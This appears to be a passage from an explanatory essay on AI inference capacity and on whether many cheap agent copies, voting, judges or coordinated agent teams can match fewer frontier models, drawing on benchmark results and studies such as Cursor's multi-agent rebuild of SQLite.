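| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

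The number of sessions varies 40-fold even with the same chips and model. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for real agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, while real agents reuse much of their earlier input. This reuse is partly why SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes AgentX, switched to recorded coding sessions.

Epoch AI expects this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. Two years of that growth would raise the 170 million sessions in the middle row to about 2 billion, close to Li's 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two calculations use different models and sets of chips, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the figure is the right order of magnitude.

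### Demand may be growing faster

The number of agents that actually run also depends on demand, which Epoch AI estimates at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. This is what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as staff at two large technology companies. The low end is based on Meta, whose employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. The high end is based on Apple, where some engineers reportedly had a budget of $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6.

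Total use has been growing about 10-fold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If demand kept growing at that rate and supply grew 3.4-fold a year, demand would overtake the 6 billion tokens in the middle row of the table within about three years starting from the low end of the range, or within five months starting from the high end. At the longest contexts, supply may already have fallen short. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

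But token totals are a poor measure of demand for hardware, because they mix large models with small ones and include text that agents reread. According to Downing, the head of the research firm Futurum predicts that agents will eventually use ten times as many tokens as people, up from about five times now. If most of the growth is rereading, it will strain the supply of memory more than that of processors.

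A shortage would probably affect which models people run more than how many copies they run. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise, leading companies to reserve them for valuable work such as programming and everyday users to switch to smaller models. The total number of copies could then keep growing quickly even if copies of frontier models remained scarce.

### Copies at a fixed ability and copies at the frontier

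Smaller models can take over this work because they keep improving. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI looked at five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a fall of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

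A company that can afford 1,000 copies at some level of ability this year could therefore afford about 13,000 next year and 170,000 the year after, without spending any more. Companies are spending more, too. OpenAI's spending on computing grows about 3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the share that goes to running models stayed the same, OpenAI could run about 39 times as many copies of the same ability each year. (Multiplying the 13-fold fall by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would give an even larger number, but it would count better chips twice, since they are one of the reasons for the falling cost.)

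The number of frontier-model copies grows much more slowly, because each new frontier model tends to need more computation to run than the last. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with five times the compute has about 2.2 times as many weights, so each token takes about 2.2 times as much computation. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, the number of frontier copies would about double each year. This estimate is rough because developers don't publish the sizes of their best models and may have kept them smaller than the rule suggests.

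In May 2026, a customer could run seven or eight copies of a model about eight months behind the frontier for the price of one frontier copy. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities as GPT-5 had the previous August, and output from GPT-5.5, released in April, cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi's. Epoch AI guesses that half the price of OpenAI's models is profit and that Kimi is priced close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost a little under four times as much to run.

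The 13-fold figure may not apply to long jobs. A benchmark question in mathematics or science has a definite answer that a model can reach in one session. A week-long software project requires an agent to keep track of its earlier work and recover from mistakes, and a model that matches last year's best models on the benchmarks may still be worse than they were at such a project. If so, the number of copies that can do a particular long job is growing more slowly than the benchmark prices suggest.

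## Can many weaker copies match a few stronger ones?

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem, let each work on it separately, and keep a right answer if one turns up. Suppose each copy solves the problem with probability p. Each then fails with probability 1 − p, and k copies all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

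coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers also use "coverage" for the share of a benchmark's problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

If a strong copy solves a problem half the time, a weak copy whose chance of success per try (p) is 0.05 needs 14 tries to do as well, and one with a p of 0.001 needs about 693. A copy with a p of zero never solves it. When p is small, the number of tries needed is roughly 0.69 ÷ p, so a copy that is a tenth as likely to succeed needs about ten times as many tries.

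A language model chooses its words partly at random, so every possible text has some probability. With unlimited tries, it would eventually solve every problem, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues noted in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). But p, the chance of solving a given problem in one try, can be too small for repeated tries to help in practice. If all 1.9 billion of the cheap agents in Epoch AI's estimate tried one problem once each, they would have an even chance of solving it only if p were at least 4 in 10 billion.

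### Coverage on real benchmarks

The formula works for a single problem, but it gives the wrong answer if p is a model's average score on a benchmark. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can defend software against attack, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67.1% of its attempts. If every task had a p of 0.671, four attempts per task would solve 98.8% of them. In the test, four attempts solved only 79.2%, because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Of the 250 tasks, there were 20 that none of the eleven agents solved.

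Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, work out how slowly coverage then rises. If success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that statisticians often use for probabilities, the unsolved share of a benchmark eventually shrinks in proportion to k^−α, where k is the number of tries. A small α means the model has almost no chance of solving many of the problems on any one try. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many tries, which is 4 times if α is 0.5 and about 1,000 times if α is 0.1.

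Even so, repeated attempts can bring large gains. Brown and colleagues gave two versions of Llama 3 up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in sets of mathematics questions, programming contests and formal proofs. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

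Smaller models gained even more in proportion. Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of the programming contest problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million weights, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. But none of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion weights, solved a single contest problem in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training.

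Luck probably accounts for a lot of the 57%, because many of the answers are short numbers and 10,000 guesses will hit some of them. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier school problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, but those answers came from Llama 3 8B, a much better model. A program that passes a long list of tests, or a proof that passes a proof checker, is far harder to produce by luck.

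### Why the verifier matters

With a proof checker, a group of copies needs only one correct proof. If a thousand copies submit proofs and 999 are wrong, the checker rejects those 999, and the failures waste only computing power. The group's performance therefore equals its coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one copy solves.

Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results on the same solution. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

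Tests that accept wrong solutions hurt weak copies more than strong ones. Suppose a test suite passes every right solution and also 1 in 100 wrong ones. Among the solutions that pass, the share that are right is:

p ÷ (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

If a strong copy has a 0.5 chance (p) of being right on each try, 99% of the solutions that pass the verifier are right. That share falls to 84% when p is 0.05, and to only 9% when p is 0.001. Running more copies doesn't raise the share, because it adds right and wrong solutions in the same proportion. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) reports that Stroebl and colleagues have shown in general that a verifier's errors limit the gain from repeated tries.

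### Voting

Many questions have no proof checker or test suite to identify the right answer. The easiest way to choose an answer is then to take a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%.

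When copies vote on a question with many possible answers, the most common answer wins, even if it gets less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand copies is then less reliable than a single copy, because the right answer will almost certainly get several hundred votes but lose to that wrong answer.

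Bay and Yearick measured this using a public record of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, attempting each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single try was right about 27% of the time. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose to 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 tries. Voting did better than Condorcet's yes-or-no case would suggest, since the model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time. On many of the others, its wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer won with a minority of the votes.

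Brown and colleagues had found the same gap with Llama 3 8B. As the number of tries increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage on competition mathematics rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tested three ways of picking an answer, using votes, a model trained to score answers, or both. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy.

### Correlated errors

Condorcet's theorem requires voters whose mistakes are independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of voters:

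effective voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a ρ of 0.3, 100 copies count as about three independent voters. A million copies count as barely more, because the number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 3.3. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, far below the 98% above.

The formula describes how precisely a group's average can be measured, and Bay and Yearick warn against reading it as an exact rule for votes. In this case, though, its result agrees with their approximation for a very large group with the same p and ρ, which also gives about 65%.

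Nearly all of the correlation between copies of a single model comes from some problems being harder for the model than others. Bay and Yearick found that repeated runs on one problem behave like independent tosses of a coin whose odds depend on the problem. One copy's failure suggests that the problem is hard for the model, so the other copies will probably fail too.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three sets of data, the largest of which covered 349 models. Pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

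When models tend to make the same mistakes, a panel of them is worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made them worth 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

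A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, and the majority vote was right 84.3% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of what the group knew, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about as often.

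Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models fail on the same question, which limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of their answers. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of competition mathematics problems, and all 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed on the same 7.9%. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the answer options and asked 79 of the questions again, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

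These percentages are each based on 5 to 17 problems, so they are imprecise. Some of the shared failures could also be due to errors in the answer key. In Brown and colleagues' test, Llama 3 70B found the official answer to all but one of the school mathematics problems, and the official answer to that one was wrong.

Mixing models helped only when they were about equally good. Across 455 groups of three models on a hard benchmark, voting scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by about 2.7 points.

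### Choosing with a judge

A model can also pick an answer by reading the attempts and judging them. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how well this works for small models. Agents typed commands to carry out two sets of computer tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Two small models, with 9 billion weights each, made 32 attempts per task, as did GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on these tasks.

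With perfect checking, the small models did well. Tmax-9B, the better of the two, solved 55.1% of the easier set with one try and 84.0% with 32, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with one. On the harder set, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% with 32 tries, almost the same as GLM-5.2's 62.3% with one.

Suvarna and colleagues then took 32 attempts per task by the other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and asked each model to pick the attempt most likely to be right.

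| How the answer was chosen | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt at random | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of 32 as judged by Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of 32 as judged by GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of 32 with perfect checking | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made good use of its 32 attempts only when something else checked them. On one task, it succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. Even with GLM-5.2 as the judge, the chosen attempts did worse than a single attempt by GLM-5.2.

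Qwen3.5-9B never solved some of the tasks. On one of them, it failed all 32 attempts despite predicting an 88% chance of success, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 out of 32. Qwen3.5-9B's chance of success per attempt may not be zero, since a copy with a 9% chance would fail 32 times in a row about one time in 20. But even 9% is far below GLM-5.2's success rate of 81%.

Judging works better in other settings. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, to repair bugs. One attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs, and at least one of eight attempts worked for 79.0%. Models then criticised the attempts and compared them in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests, to choose which to use. This raised the success rate from 67.0% to 76.4%, more than three quarters of the improvement possible if they had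 always picked a working attempt when there was one.

They also proved that a judge doesn't have to be very good. If a judge prefers the right solution with probability ½ + σ, the chance that a majority of r independent judgments is wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²). For a judge that is right 55% of the time, the majority of 1,000 judgments would therefore be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the judge must be better than chance on every pair. If it usually prefers one particular wrong solution, repeating the question makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as in Condorcet's 40% case.

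Better information can improve a judge without making the model stronger. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed the judge more of the surrounding code, σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the judge recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method for web research that breaks the question into smaller ones and checks each answer against the evidence. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while methods that gave each attempt a single overall score improved at first and then slowed or stopped.

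Cheap models may also be good enough to do some of the judging. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that they agreed with human graders about as often as frontier models did on whether a proof was acceptable. A vote among three cheap models was no better than the strongest of the three alone and cost about five times as much. Frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality.

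Checking uses computing power that could have gone to more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) suggests doing a small trial run to measure the judge's errors and how strongly the attempts correlate, then dividing the computing power accordingly.

### Tests with equal compute

Comparing models by number of tries isn't fair if a weak copy uses almost as much computation per try as a strong one. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B using equal amounts of computation. The small model had higher coverage on both sets of mathematics questions and on formal proofs, but the large model was almost always the better choice on programming contests.

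Several attempts with a weaker model can fix more bugs than one attempt with a stronger model, and cost less. In a 2024 comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. Each Claude attempt cost about as much as 24 DeepSeek attempts. Tests with newer models have given more mixed results.

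In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran models on a single H100 chip for five hours in a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nitarach ran several attempts at each problem in parallel and chose the answer by a vote among them. With eight attempts per problem, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0 with eight attempts per problem and only 26 with 32 attempts.

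The extra attempts hurt because they had to share the same chip and five hours. Each had less time, and the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%. Nitarach also tried giving the copies different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but no mixture was reliably better than eight identical copies.

The test is only limited evidence about models that use far less compute, because the smaller model saves only about 30% of the arithmetic, using 3.6 billion weights per token against the larger model's 5.1 billion. The test also relied on voting to choose answers. According to the competition's hosts, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included a right answer on about 45 or 46 problems, and 100 attempts on about 49. A good way of checking answers would have helped almost as much as switching from the smaller model to the larger one.

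Cheap models did better at finding software bugs. *PROBE* (2026) tested whether an agent could find, by itself, the bugs that a project's maintainers had fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna found 17.3% of them for $131 at its highest effort setting. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol found 11.4% for $276 at low effort and 20.8% for $1,185 at high effort. The extra money bought more effort within each run, so this is evidence for cheap computing power more than for large numbers of copies. *PROBE* also ran each setting only once.

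Weak models can lose their price advantage by using more tokens. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), a Qwen model on a local computer scored 37 and 24 out of 42 in two runs on a programming task, while frontier models scored close to 42. At the same price per token, the two runs would have cost about 11 and 50 times as much as a typical frontier run. *FormulaCode* (2026), a test of whether agents can make large programs run faster, found that expensive models ranked best even after adjusting for cost, partly because weaker models often used more tokens.

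### An exchange rate

The Rasch model, a standard model from the theory of testing, gives a simple first estimate of how many weak copies match one strong copy. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success equals an AI model's ability minus the problem's difficulty, so a stronger AI model has better odds by the same factor on every problem. If that factor is 20, about 20 weak tries have the same chance of at least one success as one strong try, on any problem that both models rarely solve.

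Brown and colleagues found that models of the same family had coverage curves of nearly the same shape on the same task, and that the weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's tries.

Matching a strong model seems to take more copies of a weak one when the problems are hard. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models on programming contests. Models released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear, solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with about 18% predicted from their results on easier ones. Their odds of success were about 1.5 times higher than predicted, so an older model would need about 50% more tries to match a newer one than the Rasch model implies.

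The estimates that Li and Bye summarise show how many weak copies the hardware can offer in return. With 1.9 billion cheap agents or 33 to 171 million frontier agents on the same chips, there are 11 to 58 cheap agents for each frontier agent. This ratio gives a break-even point. If checking is perfect and every attempt takes the same time, a cheap agent needs at least the following chance of success to be the better use of the chips:

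| Frontier agent's chance with one try | Cheap agent's break-even chance, 11 tries | Cheap agent's break-even chance, 58 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 19% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 34% | 7.6% |

These thresholds are low enough that a weaker agent that succeeds one time in five would beat a frontier agent that succeeds nine times in ten, even at the less favourable ratio. But if the weaker agent takes five times as long per attempt, as it might if it uses more tokens, the hardware allows only 2 to 12 tries instead of 11 to 58.

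On simple work, one cheap copy can replace one expensive copy, which saves the full difference in price. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that models with fewer than 5 billion weights could reliably follow instructions and use a single tool, for at most a tenth of a cent per completed task. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5 was clearly ahead of an open model with 26 billion weights. The gap between small and large models also depends on the subject. In *From Small to Large* (2026), larger models led smaller ones from the same company by 8.8 points on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but by only 1.3 points on questions about medical research papers.

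On the harder computer tasks in Suvarna and colleagues' test, about 32 copies of a small model matched one GLM-5.2, as long as checking was perfect. The small model has 9 billion weights, so if attempts are equally long, 32 of its attempts take as much arithmetic as one attempt by a model that uses 288 billion weights per token. The copies save arithmetic only if GLM-5.2 uses more than 288 billion weights per token.

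When Qwen3.5-9B had to choose among its own attempts, 32 weren't enough on either set. On the easier set, most of the improvement came in the first eight attempts, so probably no number would have been enough.

For frontier research tasks, there may not yet be a useful rate for trading weaker copies against stronger ones. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), agents try to reproduce a computer science paper's contribution after the benchmark's designers have deleted it from the code. The best of 12 agents passed 58% of the 48 tasks, and all 12 failed the same 16. Each agent had only one try per task, so agents would probably solve some of the 16 with more tries, but nobody knows how many.

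Repetition is another problem in long searches. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) asked models to propose chemical compositions that might form stable crystals. After about 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, GPT-5.4 mini repeated itself more often than it found promising new compositions, while the larger model repeated itself less. The model could see earlier proposals in this experiment, but separate copies can't see each other's, so they might repeat even more unless each is given a different region to search.

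### A thousand adequate detectives

Both sides of this question have argued over Claude Mythos, which Anthropic presented as unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The security company AISLE reported that small open models could find some of the same flaws. In The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE's Stanislav Fort compares cheap models to "a thousand adequate detectives". Fort argues that they will find more bugs than one brilliant detective who must pick a few places to check, because they can search all of the code.

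There is a good argument for using many weaker copies on work that people can divide in advance. For example, a large program can have thousands of files, and a cheap copy can read each one. No copy has to be right about the whole program, and a copy that fails on one file doesn't stop the others from succeeding on theirs.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that AISLE had given the small models an easier task. The study didn't show that a cheap model could search a large body of code and find the flaws that Mythos found. Finding the right few lines was part of the work. If spotting a flaw requires considering several files together, copies that each read one file will all miss it, no matter how many copies there are.

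AISLE's supporters can answer that software could hand every piece of code to a cheap copy, so no model would have to find the right lines first. But that would produce a great many false alarms. In *PROBE*, at most 8.1% of an agent's reports matched a bug the maintainers had fixed. Some of the other reports may have described real bugs nobody had fixed yet, but someone would have to check them all.

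A working exploit, meaning a program that uses a reported flaw to break in, would confirm that the flaw is real. The Decoder notes that Mythos may still be better than small models at building exploits. If so, it would be sensible for now to have cheap copies search all the code and a few frontier copies test what they find.

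## What changes when the copies work as a team?

Copies that attempt a problem separately repeat much of one another's work and don't learn from what the others have tried. In a team, they divide a job and build on one another's results, so they can take on one too large for a single copy. But they have to spend some of their effort on avoiding interference with each other's work.

### How a team runs

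Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a team of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* explains that planner agents split the goal into parts and kept splitting the large ones until each part was small enough for one agent. Worker agents then wrote the code for the parts in parallel. Reviewers checked the results, and a version control system (software that records every change to the code) merged them into one shared program.

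An agent working alone has to keep both the overall plan and the details of what it is writing in its context. Lin thinks this is why single agents drift off course on long jobs. A team gives all the planning to planners and all the coding to workers, so each agent has room in its context for its own part. This division may help more than working in parallel does.

Teams can also waste a lot of work. Cursor ran an older and a newer version of its coordination software on the same task with the same model, Grok 4.5. In about two hours, agents in the old version made 68,000 changes to the code, roughly 70 times the pace of the new version. They ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents had made incompatible changes to the same file. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts. Planners that didn't know about each other built three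 packages for the same database language. Cursor stopped the run early. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and by then its database correctly answered 80% of the queries in a test suite that the agents didn't know about.

Most of the fixes would be familiar to a human manager. Planners now make the design decisions themselves, record them in a shared document, and have to ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. When two workers' changes collide, a neutral third agent merges them, because the workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. If a file grows so large that changes keep colliding in it, the system blocks new changes until another agent has split it up. Every new agent starts with a short guide that earlier agents wrote about what had surprised them.

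Some reviewers read everything the worker had done, some saw only the result, and some saw only the code as a whole. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models. Reviewers that differ in these ways are less likely to make the same mistakes. Lin suspects the reviews did a lot to keep quality up, and they cost much less than the work they checked.

Better coordination also produced much shorter programs. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old version's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new version's had 9,908.

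### Why long chains limit the gain

However well agents coordinate, some steps can't start until others have finished. Suppose a job has 100 steps that take an hour each, and the longest chain, in which every step needs the result of the one before, has 20 steps. One agent needs 100 hours. A team of any size needs at least 20, so it can be at most five times as fast:

largest possible speed-up = total work ÷ work in the longest chain

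*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams on tasks of this kind. Each task is a graph of steps linked by their dependencies, and a step is ready once all the steps it depends on are done. Whenever an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step elsewhere in the graph.

The simulated tasks imitate two real research projects, which searched for better ways to train a language model and an image generator, respectively. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and each step builds on at least one step in the layer above. Steps take 1 unit of time at the top and 10 at the bottom, so a chain through all the layers takes about 94 units. An average step takes roughly 4 units, so one agent would need about 3,000 units to finish everything. Because the steps in a chain must be done in order, even a million agents could be at most about 32 times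 as fast as one.

Even a team that wants only the best result has to work through a long chain of steps. In the two real projects, the best training method was 94% and 92% of the way down the graph. More agents can try more variations in each layer, but they still have to go through the layers in order.

Copies working as a team can still make each layer more likely to succeed, because they can test several variations before choosing which to build on. In the simulation, about five in six variations near the top improve on the step they build on, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer. If three agents each try a different variation in that layer, the chance that at least one is an improvement is about 70%.

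### What ten times the agents are worth

In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), a short essay that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much effort teams lose. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well, so each member used half as many tokens as the single agent. Since the four work at the same time, the team can in theory finish in half the time.

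The parallel exponent, λ, expresses this as a general rule. If N agents work in parallel, they achieve as much as one agent that puts in N^λ times the effort of each team member. In Ord's example, the single agent uses twice as many tokens as each of the four members, so 4^λ = 2 and λ is 0.5. For any number of agents:

time the team needs = time one agent needs ÷ N^λ

tokens the team needs = tokens one agent needs × N^(1 − λ)

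A λ of 1 would mean that the team wastes nothing, and a λ of 0 would mean that extra agents don't help. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows what these values would imply for larger teams.

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Total tokens, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total tokens, λ = 0.7 |
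|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 630 times | 16 times |

Economists call this kind of loss "stepping on toes" and use the same exponent for human researchers. Ord had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would have made a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely.

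On a given job, λ can't stay constant as the team grows, because the longest chain of dependent steps eventually limits the speed-up. In a typical task from Chai's simulation, that limit is 32-fold. A team would reach it with about 140 agents if λ were 0.7, or about 1,000 if λ were 0.5.

Some teams reach their limit much sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests in which agents built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. If writing tokens takes up most of an agent's time, teams much larger than eight were slower as well as more expensive. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

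### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents that had the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of working. The teams had up to four agents and worked in one of four ways: with a coordinator, through discussion as equals, with both, or separately, in which case the system put their answers together without comparing them.

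The table gives the average success rates for single agents and two of the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

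Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis. A single agent researching a merger did one search after another and ran out of steps before it had covered everything. In the team, one agent read the regulatory news, another went through company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at crafting. To make a wall in the game, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in a grid and crafts the item. In the teams, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The task is a few steps that must be done in order, so the team could do almost nothing in parallel, and its messages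 used computing power that a single agent could have spent on the task.

Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average. This average isn't very informative, because it depends on how many of the chosen tasks can be divided well among agents.

A statistical model of the results suggests that adding agents starts to make results worse once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. A team then has less room to improve, but coordination takes just as much work. The software results fit this pattern, since single agents fixed 52% of the bugs and every kind of team did slightly worse. Other results don't. On office tasks, single agents succeeded 63% of the time, but teams of equals reached 66%. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, but coordinators still made results worse.

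The true threshold could also be well above or below 45%. Kim and colleagues calculated the 45% figure by dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first, the direct effect of the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their model is better at choosing between ways of working than at predicting scores. It picked the best one in 87% of the cases set aside for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice, but it explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

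The paper also estimates that errors multiply 17.2-fold when agents work separately and nothing checks their answers, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checks the work before combining it. These figures, estimated from records of the agents' work, measure how much extra computation coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks the teams get wrong. Agents working separately succeeded at 37.0% of the tasks on average, and single agents at 46.6%, so the separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. After the statistical model accounted for other differences between the teams, error multiplication had no significant effect on success.

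These results are also weak evidence of how well separate attempts can do with a good verifier, because nothing in this test selected the agents' best answer.

Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. For a team of four, 1.6 times the tokens would give a λ of about 0.66, close to the top of Ord's range. If a team of four needs more than four times the tokens, λ is negative and the team takes longer than one agent. So Ord's range looks reasonable for tasks that divide well, but too high for many others.

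The strongest models in the study were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it's hard to tell how newer ones would change the results. Better models may coordinate better, but a team of them also has less room to improve on what one can do alone. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that the benefits of teams shrink as the models improve.

### Strong planners and cheap workers

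A team doesn't have to use the same model for every job. The SQLite project tested four combinations of planners and workers, and with the new version of the coordination software, all four produced similar results. After four hours, their databases passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all of them eventually passed every test. The four combinations differed greatly in cost.

| Planner | Worker | Cost of planners | Cost of workers | Total |
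|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own fast, cheap model. Using it for the workers accounts for 97% of the difference in total cost. Workers produced at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and over 90% in most, so their price matters far more than the planner's.

Lin's explanation is that a large project needs a frontier model at only a few moments, mainly when an agent has to divide up the work or make a design decision. After that, a cheaper model only has to follow detailed instructions. This may be why cheap models do better in such a team than alone on a hard problem. In programming, cheap models also get quick feedback, because code that doesn't fit with the rest of the program often fails to compile.

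A better planner can make the whole run more expensive. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but its planning cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. However, the Composer workers under Fable used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, which made the whole run substantially more expensive.

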